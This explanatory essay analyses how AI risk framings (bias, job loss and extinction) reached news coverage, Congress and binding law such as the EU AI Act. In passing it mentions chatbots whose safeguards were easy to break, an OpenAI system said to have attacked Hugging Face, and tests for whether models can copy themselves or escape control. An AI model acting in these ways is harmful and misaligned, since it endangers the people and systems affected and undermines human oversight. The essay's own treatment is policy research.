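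Extinction had no category of its own and fell under failures and limitations of AI systems. That category reached 20.0 per cent in the United States and 21.4 per cent in Israel, the two highest figures. It also included chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break, so it cannot be used to measure existential-risk framing. Schiff's "ethics" frame for federal documents was also too broad for that purpose.

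The American articles show even more clearly how one label can cover unrelated worries. Allaham and colleagues grouped American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 per cent of right-leaning outlets' articles about harms, but in 24.9 per cent of left-leaning outlets' articles. These figures alone don't show that conservative media had taken up the civil rights groups' cause.

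Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets both wrote about biased AI, but they mostly raised different complaints. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots favoured the left and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match when she was eight months pregnant. A legislator who wanted to act on the first set of complaints would write a very different bill from one who wanted to act on the second.

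Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets also differed in their coverage of extinction, though less sharply. In their 27-country sample, Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 9.1 per cent of right-leaning outlets' articles about harms and 6.8 per cent of left-leaning outlets'. In the American sample, right-leaning outlets that wrote about unsafe AI systems tended to describe catastrophe or loss of control, while left-leaning ones described unreliable products.

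*Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) examines how Fox News, an influential outlet, has presented AI's risks since ChatGPT's release. It uses discourse analysis, a close reading of how language presents a subject, which is better suited to identifying the kinds of danger an outlet describes than to measuring how often it describes each one. Hansen found that Fox News mainly presented AI risk as a Chinese threat to the nation, as overreach by "the Left", and as something for individuals to guard against themselves. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism.

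The name is a political judgement, and Hansen openly writes with the aim of making AI better for society. But the pattern fits the counts of right-leaning coverage and is relevant to the fifth explanation. If Fox News influenced Republican lawmakers, it gave them much more reason to beat China and to stop companies from building liberal opinions into chatbots than to require audits of hiring software.

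The news studies found more coverage of jobs, fraud and fake videos than of extinction, so it is hard to argue that the volume of coverage led governments to take up extinction risk. Something else must have made that risk stand out, such as the fame of the people giving the warning, a prominent headline or a private meeting.

### Five million tweets and 1,477 from Congress

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether lawmakers in the United States followed the press or the public by comparing how much attention all three paid to AI each week from January 2017 to December 2019.

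He collected about 4.9 million public messages on Twitter (now X) with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by the 291 members of Congress who tweeted about it in those three years, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He then searched each text for words linked to innovation, ethics or competition. For example, a tweet with the word "startup" counted as innovation framing, and one with "China" as competition framing. A text could have more than one framing or none.

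| Share of AI messages that used each framing | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Congressional tweets | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 90% | 68% | 69% |

The newspaper's figures are high mainly because a long article has room for more of the listed words than a tweet does, so it makes more sense to compare the public with Congress. Ethics made up a much larger share of Congress's AI tweets than of the public's, and that share grew much faster, from almost nothing in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the public's rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Members of Congress probably heard about the subject from specialists, advocacy groups, their own staff or the press, and evidently not from the mass of people tweeting about AI.

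Congress's interest in AI also showed in its legislation and reports, not just on Twitter. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of AI in bills, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports. There were more than three times as many in the 2019–2020 Congress as in the previous one, and 173 pieces of legislation were about AI or contained language on it. These counts cover AI in general, so they confirm that attention to AI grew but not that talk about ethics did.

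### What the models do

Public and congressional tweets about AI both increased over the three years. Any two things that grow over the same period will look related, even if neither affects the other. Schiff's first method, ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), is a way to remove this kind of false match.

The name describes three adjustments. "Autoregressive" means that the model can use a series' own recent values to predict the next one, since a busy week often follows another busy week. "Integrated" means that it works with changes from one week to the next instead of totals, which removes a steady upward trend. "Moving average" means that an unexpected jump in one week can carry over into the next. For his main comparison, Schiff used the second and third adjustments but not the first, which gives roughly this equation:

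change in Congress's tweets = β × change in the public's tweets + this week's surprise + θ × last week's surprise

Here a "surprise" is whatever the model fails to predict, and θ is the part of last week's surprise that carries over. The number of interest, β, is positive if Congress tends to tweet more about AI in weeks when the public does too.

Schiff reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in public tweets was associated with 1.49 more congressional tweets about AI that week, an increase of 22.4 per cent over Congress's weekly base of 6.66. A standard deviation measures how far the weekly count typically differs from its average, so a rise of this size means a fairly busy but not extraordinary week.

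The base is a little puzzling, because 1,477 tweets over 156 weeks average about 9.5 a week, which would make the increase nearer 16 per cent. Either way, the effect is one or two tweets a week from the whole of Congress.

| Subject of Congress's tweets | Weekly base | Extra tweets in a busy week for the public | Extra tweets in a busy week for the *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 (22.4%, p = 0.003) | 0.87 (13.1%, p = 0.024) |
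| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 (20.2%, p = 0.015) | 0.41 (18.0%, p = 0.012) |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 (13.1%, p = 0.149) | 0.27 (13.6%, p = 0.079) |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 (3.7%, p = 0.733) | 0.03 (3.7%, p = 0.736) |

In each row, Schiff compared public and congressional tweets on the same subject, such as innovation. He concludes that the public influences Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but plays no special role in drawing its attention to ethics.

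### Why the ethics result does not prove that there was no effect

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if there were no link. For ethics it was 0.149, or about 15 in 100. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5 in 100. The innovation result, at 1.5 in 100, meets that standard.

The ethics result was not statistically significant, which means only that the data could not rule out chance. The best estimate for ethics was still a 13.1 per cent increase, well over half the size of the innovation effect. Rough ranges calculated from the p-values show that the data are compatible with an ethics effect anywhere from about −5 to +31 per cent, and an innovation effect from about 4 to 36 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the study cannot show that Congress responded more to public talk of innovation than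 of ethics.

The word lists also made an ethics effect harder to find. Schiff checked them against 1,000 public tweets he had classified by hand. The innovation list caught 95 per cent of the tweets it should have, but the ethics list caught only 70 per cent. Random gaps in a measurement like this usually make a real link look weaker.

The ethics list was also broad. It included words for bias, discrimination and unemployment, but also "safe", "humanity", "human control", "privacy" and "sustainability". If the public tweeted about lost jobs in the same week that senators tweeted about racist software, the tweets would count as agreement in the model. If Congress responded strongly to one of these worries and ignored the rest, the link for ethics as a whole could be weak. The study therefore cannot show which of the three risk framings had public support.

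Schiff's other checks lend some support to his reading. When he modelled each member of Congress separately, the results for AI in general and for innovation hardly changed, but the ethics effect shrank to about 0.1 extra tweets a week, with a p-value of 0.47. A cautious conclusion is that any public influence on Congress's talk about ethics was probably modest, and three years of sparse data are not enough to measure it.

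### Who moved first on Twitter

The ARIMA results compare tweets from the same week, so they do not show that the public moved before Congress. When Schiff tested whether public tweets predicted congressional tweets one, two or three weeks later, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. A hearing, a new product or a scandal could have set both groups tweeting within a few days.

The link between Congress's tweets and the public's may be less one-sided than it looks. A one-standard-deviation rise in public tweets went with 22.4 per cent more tweets from Congress, while the same rise in Congress's tweets went with only 2.4 per cent more from the public. But the p-values for the two links were almost identical, at 0.002 and 0.003. Congress's handful of weekly tweets can easily double or halve, while the public's total of about 31,000 a week is probably much steadier in percentage terms,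 so two series that merely moved together could produce the same contrast.

Schiff's second method, vector autoregression, addresses timing more directly. It predicts each group's attention to AI from all three groups' attention over the previous two weeks. If last week's public tweets improve the forecast of this week's congressional tweets, even after the model accounts for Congress's own recent tweets and the newspaper's coverage, then the public's activity at least came first. A researcher can also simulate a sudden burst of public tweets and follow its effect on the other two groups over the next few weeks.

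Under this method, public tweets accounted for about 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and *New York Times* articles for 4 to 5 per cent. Other groups accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in the public's or the newspaper's attention. The simulated bursts again had a clear effect on Congress's attention to AI in general and to innovation, but not to ethics or competition.

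This is the study's best evidence that the public led, but it is not strong, because Schiff also ran tests that pointed more to influence within the same week than to influence from earlier weeks. The simulation has to attribute changes within a week to one group or another, and the result can depend on the order in which the researcher enters the groups. The models also leave out events and elections, which might have influenced all the groups.

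"The public" here means people who put #AI in a tweet. Schiff expects them to be younger, more male, better educated and more liberal than Americans overall, and many of them probably worked with the technology. That may explain why so few of their tweets were about ethics. A 2019 study by Pablo Barberá and colleagues covered 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress, although more attentive groups, such as each party's supporters, had a modest influence. People who tweet about AI are much closer to an attentive group than to a cross-section of voters, which may also help explain why Schiff's findings differ from that study's.

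### An experiment on state legislators

An experiment avoids the problem of timing because the researchers decide who receives a message and when. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a leading AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the United States. Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random.

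The emails differed in content and framing. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank, as a basis for comparison. Each type came with either an economic framing, which stressed technological competition, or an ethical one. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Detroit's wrongful arrest of Robert Williams.

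Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent relative to the plain description, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. If the groups were of equal size, for every 100 offices that engaged with the plain email, about 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with a story. Schiff and Schiff cautiously conclude that stories worked just as well as expertise, despite the higher figure for stories. They also found that the ethical and economic framings did equally well, regardless of party.

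Engagement meant that someone clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI that the researchers held that December. A click may have come from an aide, and it shows only that someone gave the email a little time. In Kingdon's terms, the experiment tested whether a policy entrepreneur can get the attention of a legislator's office. The researchers did not measure whether legislators changed their minds, introduced a bill or voted differently.

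The experiment also included no opposing lobbying. A real campaign for audits of hiring software would compete with emails from companies and trade groups, and a legislator might read the story about Williams with interest and still vote with the local chamber of commerce. The results are therefore consistent with the record in Congress, where bias attracted plenty of attention but the Algorithmic Accountability Act never passed.

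Legislatures engaged more when they had more staff and longer sessions, and when their states had previously done less on AI. Smaller legislatures, which have the least help in understanding AI, were harder to reach. A campaign group with limited money would do best to approach well-staffed legislatures that have not yet taken up AI.

### What none of this covers

Several of these results support the first explanation. A story about one wrongly arrested man engaged legislators as much as a fact sheet did, and Congress's interest in ethics grew with little sign of pressure from people tweeting about AI. This is consistent with researchers and civil rights groups taking their case directly to lawmakers. The fifth explanation has weaker support. Congress's clearest link with the public was on innovation, but the figures can't be used to distinguish that link from the one on ethics, and state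 legislators showed no preference for economic arguments.

The evidence for the second and fourth explanations is indirect. Extinction appeared in about 7 per cent of articles on AI's harms, yet it reached the top of an international summit's agenda, so ministers probably did not get their priorities from most news coverage. Private access by experts or companies could explain the difference, but none of these studies observed a private meeting.

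The third explanation is the hardest to judge, although research on attention should have helped it the most. Schiff's data end in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and the emails to state legislators went out a year before the release. Neither study tested a message about extinction. The studies of news coverage include 2023, but the researchers did not compare the timing of the coverage with what lawmakers said or did.

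Newer work on legislators' own words has the same gap. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined what members of 33 parliaments say about AI and work, and found that lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1 per cent of what they said about threats. The press also gave economic harm much attention, but this match does not show which came first. A study of speeches about work will also naturally find worries about jobs.

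Repeating Schiff's study for 2023 would be difficult. Twitter ended free access to its data that year, and a weekly model would have only about ten observations between Britain's white paper and the announcement of the summit. Daily counts of coverage would help, but a researcher would also need ministers' diaries and briefing papers to find out whether officials had chosen their subject before reading about it in the news.

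## Why did concern about jobs lead to so little AI law?

The warning about jobs had the best start of the three. There was a famous estimate of the jobs at risk by 2013, newspapers gave the issue far more space than extinction, and unions with millions of members had good reason to press it. Governments also had employment ministries, monthly statistics and a long history of labour law to build on. But by the end of 2024, almost no law in the United States, Britain or the EU dealt with people losing their jobs to AI. The few AI rules that workers won mostly covered how employers treat their current workers.

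### The 47 per cent estimate

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk from automation. With a group of machine-learning researchers at Oxford, they began with 70 occupations they felt sure about. They marked an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, and 0 if it could not. They then trained a statistical model on those marks and on nine official ratings of each occupation, such as how much finger dexterity, originality or negotiation it requires. The model gave each of 702 occupations a score, f, and converted it into a probability:

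probability of automation = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, and higher scores bring it closer to 100. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70 per cent, and added up the workers in those occupations. The total depends a good deal on the cut-off, because moving an occupation from 69 to 71 per cent adds its whole workforce.

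Given one occupation the researchers had marked as automatable and one they had not, the model would rank the first as more automatable about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that their judgements were consistent, but not that they were right about what computers would be able to do. Frey and Osborne also gave only a loose timescale, "perhaps a decade or two", and did not forecast how many jobs would disappear or be created. People who quoted the number often left these cautions out.

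The paper's acknowledgements list Nick Bostrom and several of his colleagues among those who made suggestions, and an Oxford programme that Bostrom directed co-hosted the workshop behind the paper. So some of the people who did most to spread the extinction framing also helped with the labour framing's best-known statistic.

### The White House report and the robot tax

In December 2016, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* put the share of jobs threatened over the next decade or two at anywhere from 9 per cent to the earlier estimate of 47 per cent. The low figure came from economists working for the OECD, who looked at the tasks of individual workers instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike.

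President Obama's advisers added that shrinking or closing businesses already destroyed about 6 per cent of American jobs each quarter, while other businesses created slightly more. Spread evenly over ten years, losing the 47 per cent would mean losing only about 1.2 per cent of jobs each quarter. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because a cashier whose shop closes can look for the same work at another shop, which isn't possible if the occupation disappears. The advisers conceded that much would depend on how fast jobs were lost and whether the losses were concentrated in a few occupations.

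The White House report "Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" proposed investing in AI, training people for new jobs, and helping workers through the change with measures such as stronger unemployment insurance and more bargaining power. It acknowledged that most of this would be important with or without AI. The report also came out a month before Obama left office, and in March 2017 the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that AI would not take American jobs for another 50 to 100 years and was "not even on our radar screen".

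In Brussels, Mady Delvaux's draft report on robotics, which had warned about the survival of the species, also dealt with jobs. It suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, for use in setting taxes and social security contributions, according to European Sources Online's *Taxing The Robots?*. Basic Income Earth Network's *European Parliament’s legal affairs committee wants to look into basic income* reported that the draft also invited member states to seriously consider a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work). The version the committee later adopted only called for a debate on whether to introduce one.

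Even that gave the report's opponents something to attack. Reda (2017), an MEP in the Greens' group, wrote before the vote that conservatives wanted to delete the whole clause on employment because it mentioned the idea. In the debate, another MEP said it was not the time for new taxes and preferred programmes to help workers adjust (European Parliament, 2017).

On 16 February 2017 the Parliament adopted the resolution by more than three votes to one, but without a robot tax to support or retrain displaced workers. The robotics industry had argued that such a tax would damage competitiveness and employment, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (2017). In a statement carried by EU Reporter (2017), Delvaux blamed the liberal, centre-right and conservative groups for ignoring possible harm to the job market.

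In *Civil law rules on robotics*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to monitor employment trends and support digital skills, but MEPs were not willing to discuss who would pay if robots replaced workers. Yet in the same resolution they asked the Commission to explore making sophisticated robots "electronic persons" with legal responsibility for damage.

### Andrew Yang's campaign

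The American entrepreneur Andrew Yang centred his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on automation. He argued that machines had already destroyed millions of factory jobs, that truck drivers and shop workers would be the next to lose their jobs, and that the government should pay every adult $1,000 a month. Although he was almost unknown when he started, he reached most of the televised debates.

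Yang was a good example of a policy entrepreneur, with a problem and a solution that were easy to state, but he lacked political support. He dropped out in February 2020 without winning a delegate, and his rivals preferred to blame trade deals and corporate greed for lost factory jobs. Six weeks later Congress approved payments of $1,200 to most adults, but it was responding to the pandemic, an emergency visible enough for lawmakers to accept sending people money.

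### What workers won and what they asked for

About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in May 2023, and AI became one of the main issues in their dispute with the studios. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, reached an agreement after 148 days. In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, published a draft law on AI at work that employment lawyers had helped to write. In October 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo.

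| | Writers' agreement | TUC bill | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Studios must tell writers if material they hand over is AI-generated | Employers would keep a register of AI systems and explain high-risk decisions | Platforms must explain how their systems monitor people and make decisions |
| Control | Studios cannot make writers use AI | Workers could ask a human to review a decision | A human must decide to suspend or dismiss someone |
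| Limits on AI | AI text cannot reduce a writer's credit | Ban on harmful uses of emotion recognition | Ban on processing data about emotions or private conversations |
| Replacing people | No general ban on using AI | Consultation first, but no ban | Not covered |
| Outcome | In force from September 2023 | Never became law | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

The Platform Work Directive was the labour framing's clearest success in binding law. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and the main dispute was over whether drivers and couriers were employees. EU governments agreed to it in March 2024 without the support of France or Germany. Its rules on algorithms therefore came more from a long campaign over insecure work than from the excitement about AI.

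### Why job loss did not produce similar rules

Concern about jobs led to little AI law because officials trusted the unemployment rate, and it showed no sign of a crisis. American unemployment was 4.7 per cent when the White House report came out, 3.5 per cent in late 2019 and 3.4 per cent in April 2023, when much of the world was trying ChatGPT. Anyone who warned of mass unemployment had to argue against these monthly figures, whereas people warning of extinction faced no comparable statistic. Officials also had no agreed estimate of how many jobs AI would take, but this does not by itself explain the lack of law, since governments held a summit on catastrophic risks without an agreed probability of catastrophe.

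Forecasts of job losses have not become much firmer. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders claimed in a report that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, a figure from a model based on ChatGPT. According to the CHRO Association, which represents human-resources executives, his remedies included a 32-hour week, a robot tax and a doubling of union membership, and most of them were not new. The association speaks for employers, but its description fits Kingdon's theory well, because Sanders had these solutions long before he applied them to job losses from AI.

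Almost everyone could accept training as a response to job losses. Companies wanted skilled staff, and governments could pay for courses through programmes they already ran. Obama's advisers recommended it, the European Parliament asked for it, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered retraining along with more research on AI's effects on work. Support from such different politicians makes this one of the stronger reasons why concern about jobs led to so little AI law. Treating job loss as a skills problem also makes it something for workers to solve by retraining, rather than a reason to impose new rules on employers.

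Union bargaining may have reduced the pressure for law in Hollywood, where writers could halt production and got what they wanted without a statute. But it cannot explain the lack of protection for people with no union, and only about one in ten American workers belonged to one in 2023. Unions also kept asking for laws. The TUC drafted one, and the actors' union backed a California law, signed in September 2024, that cancels some contract terms allowing a digital replica to do work a performer would have done in person.

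Governments' wish for businesses to adopt AI explains more. An employer can check hiring software for bias and keep using it, and a laboratory can test a model for dangerous abilities and then sell it. But a rule that kept people in their jobs would remove one of the main reasons for buying AI. Preventing job loss is therefore unusually hard to reconcile with a policy for growth, as the fifth explanation would predict. Still, the Platform Work Directive imposed costs on companies, so the wish for growth did not prevent every labour law.

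The theory that AI companies steered officials away from present harms fits this case poorly. Some AI company leaders talked about job losses more bluntly than ministers did. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Opposition to labour rules came at least as much from businesses that used AI, or wanted to, as from the companies that developed it.

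### How a high count can hide job loss

Workforce and education appeared as a problem in 49 of the 63 American federal documents Schiff studied, compared with 41 for fairness and bias. But he grouped all workforce problems together as a traditional economic concern, so an agency that could not hire enough engineers would add to the same total as one that feared for clerks' jobs. The total alone therefore doesn't show that officials worried a great deal about workers.

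The proposed solutions are better evidence of whether officials were worried about labour shortages or job losses. Calls to train people were very common, while proposals to strengthen the social safety net or redistribute income through taxes were so rare that Schiff dropped them from his analysis. His figures don't measure exactly how often officials discussed displacement. Measuring that would require separate codes for labour shortages, job losses and working conditions, since a government could be very worried about the first and do nothing about the others.

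*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) has a similar problem. It sorts bills into those that protect consumers from misuse or discrimination and all the rest, which it treats as mainly about economic development. A bill to study job losses, such as a 2019 Delaware measure on planning to minimise job displacement by AI, would probably fall into the second group, alongside bills to attract AI companies.

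### Unemployment and the states

Parinandi and colleagues counted 181 AI bills in state legislatures from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. Their main finding was that states with higher unemployment were less likely to pass an AI bill. If officials used unemployment as a warning sign about AI, those states should have been more likely to pass one.

The study's main model uses logistic regression to estimate how a state's chance of adopting its first AI law in a given year varies with unemployment, inflation, income, party control and other conditions. States leave the data after the year they adopt one. The chance fell most as unemployment rose from low to moderate levels, and the effect faded above about 6 per cent. Legislators also introduced fewer AI bills when unemployment was high.

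The researchers suggest that legislators feared looking inattentive to people's jobs, because voters might see AI as a job destroyer. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it or interview legislators. The pandemic is another possible explanation. Unemployment jumped in 2020, when many legislatures cut their sessions short and had more urgent business, and the model's steady time trend cannot account for one exceptional year. The result for inflation, which was also negative, is weaker still because the study used the national rate. Every state therefore had the same figure in a given year, which left only a handful of values to compare.

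The study also covers all AI laws, including those meant to promote the industry. It therefore shows only that hard times did not push states to legislate on AI, not that unemployment discouraged laws to protect workers.

### The 2025 message test

Public opinion seems to give legislators strong reason to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

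The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This format prevents people from rating every danger as very important. The repeated choices produce a ranking and a rough measure of how much more compelling one message is than another.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first on average and children second. The three messages about children did about equally well. Existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and its best result was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

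The paper names no outside client for the test. The people who wrote it also ran the test, and they worked for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI's risks; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They wanted public pressure over everyday harms to lead to rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They were therefore not neutral, but apart from having argued that extinction messages don't work, they had no obvious reason to want those messages to fail.

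Three messages are a small sample of what could be written about a subject, and a method based on comparisons cannot show that any one person would really sign a petition. More importantly, people in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The public had apparently reached the same conclusion as the White House and the European Parliament. In the researchers' earlier survey of five countries, 57 per cent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, but they ranked AI itself low among important problems.

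Concern about jobs has stayed high since then. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gizmodo reported a Blue Rose Research poll in which nearly 60 per cent preferred federal help for displaced workers over incentives for AI companies. The question's wording probably inflated that figure, because it described the incentives as letting companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US".

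Campaigners have noticed that the subject of jobs appeals to people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with present problems, starting with jobs, then moves to the OpenAI system that attacked Hugging Face, and ends with catastrophe. If campaigners follow this advice, a speech about jobs may be part of a campaign for a law that isn't about jobs.

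### Binding rules in 2025 and 2026

Most of the binding rules on AI at work from the past two years cover how employers choose and manage people. Illinois's ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and the European Parliament has asked the Commission to propose similar rules for other workplaces.

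Other attempts failed. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people. He thought it was too broad. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) survey published the same month found that significant majorities of Californians supported protecting workers whose jobs AI threatened, though the bill would not have stopped employers from replacing workers with AI. In Britain, Labour's Employment Rights Act 2025 left out the TUC's proposals on AI, and a data law passed the same year made it easier for organisations to rely on automated decisions.

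New York State has come closer to dealing with job loss itself. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024 protects state employees from having their hours or duties cut because of AI, but it does not cover private companies. Since March 2025 the state has also asked businesses that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a federal bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Companies might well blame something else, but an honest count would give officials data they lacked in 2016, when they had to choose between estimates that 9 per cent or 47 per cent of jobs were at high risk of automation.

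## Which framings reached binding law?

By 2024 officials had written so much about AI that their reports and speeches could support almost any explanation of how framings entered policy agendas. Binding law is a stricter test because somebody has to obey it and opponents have usually had a chance to remove provisions. The EU's AI Act is the most useful example because its negotiators left a dated series of texts, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through the negotiations. Comparing the texts shows which framings were there before the release and which came later.

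### Four versions of the AI Act

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, each adopt a position and then negotiate. According to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024.

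| Version | Bias | Labour | Large-scale risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Strict rules for high-risk uses, including checks of training data for bias | Software for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring people is high-risk | No rules on general-purpose models |
| Council, 2022 | Kept | Kept | Some high-risk duties for general-purpose systems |
| Parliament, 2023 | Adds assessments of effects on fundamental rights | Adds consultation of workers and a ban on emotion recognition at work | Duties for all foundation models |
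| Final law, 2024 | Kept, with a lighter assessment | Employers must inform workers, and the ban stays | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |

ChatGPT did not influence the Council's position. Ministers adopted it six days after ChatGPT's release, but their ambassadors had agreed on the text before the release, on 18 November.

### Bias was there from the start

The Commission proposed the main protections against bias 19 months before ChatGPT was released. It listed uses of AI it considered high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers, deciding on welfare benefits and some kinds of policing. Developers would have to examine their training data for possible biases, keep records and design the systems so that people could oversee them. The Commission proposed a maximum fine for bad data governance of €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever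 was higher, the same as for the uses of AI it proposed to ban.

The Council and Parliament kept this design but made parts of it less demanding. The Commission had wanted training data to be complete and free of errors, and the negotiators added "to the best extent possible". They cut the maximum fine for data failures to 3 per cent of turnover and raised the maximum for banned practices to 7 per cent. Parliament got the fundamental rights assessment it wanted, but the Council's presidency told ambassadors that it was a "light version" and "relatively easy to comply with". The assessment covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some uses by banks and insurers, so most private employers do not have to carry one out for their hiring software.

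Bias was already in the 2021 proposal, so the events of 2022 and 2023 did not put it into the Act. This timing is weaker evidence that researchers and civil rights groups did. In AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a plain-text copy of the law, Article 1 lists improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of AI before protecting health, safety and rights. The Commission also borrowed its method from EU laws on the safety of products such as toys and lifts. Bias suited that method well, because a developer can test for it before selling a product. The 2021 proposal is consistent with both an explanation based on advocacy and one based on economic aims.

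### What workers got

The labour framing was also present in 2021, in the part of the high-risk list that covers employment. *Recital 57*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes effects on people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights at work among the reasons for this category. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which explains the category to companies, instead emphasises discrimination and privacy. Hiring software can fall under either framing, so it is hard to say which one led to the category's inclusion.

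In June 2023, Parliament wanted employers to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before using a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, employers only have to inform the representatives and the affected workers. Existing duties to consult workers still apply, as the European Commission's text of *Recital 92* makes clear, so the retreat from Parliament's position was smaller than it looks. Countries may also pass laws more favourable to workers.

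The clearest gain for workers was the ban on using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission had not proposed it. None of the four versions restricted an employer's freedom to replace people with AI.

### How general-purpose models came in

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* attributes the rules on general-purpose models to the spread of generative AI. That is right about the final rules, but the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, had already asked the EU in August 2021 to cover general-purpose systems. That November Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, drafted an article on them that left most of the responsibility with whoever put such a system to a particular use.

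By late 2022 the Council wanted the makers of general-purpose systems to share that responsibility. If customers could use a system for a high-risk purpose, its maker would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, unless the instructions ruled out all such uses. The Council was still thinking about problems such as biased hiring software, and only wanted to extend the rules to companies further up the supply chain.

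The events of 2023 changed the purpose of the rules. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the Act answered the pause letter with an open letter. They promised rules to steer "very powerful artificial intelligence" in a safe direction and called for a world summit. Two months later, Parliament adopted duties for all foundation models, including one to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. An event, a response from named legislators and a legal text rarely follow one another so closely.

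The special category for the most powerful models was added last. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) is dated 6 December 2023, the day the final negotiation began. Under the proposal, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Officials would presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

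Engineers estimate that figure with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so training it took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would exceed the threshold.

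Parliament had wanted a lower threshold and the Council a higher one of 10²⁶, which GPT-4 would not have reached. The Council's figure matched the one in Joe Biden's executive order a month earlier, probably not by coincidence.

A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the company must evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

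### From a White House promise to an EU recital

The negotiators took much of their description of systemic risk from other documents. In July 2023, companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test for dangers including help with building weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and the ability of models to "make copies of themselves". The G7 countries repeated most of this list in a code of conduct on 30 October and added the danger of a chain reaction that could affect a whole city. Two days later, the Bletchley Declaration warned of "unintended issues of control".

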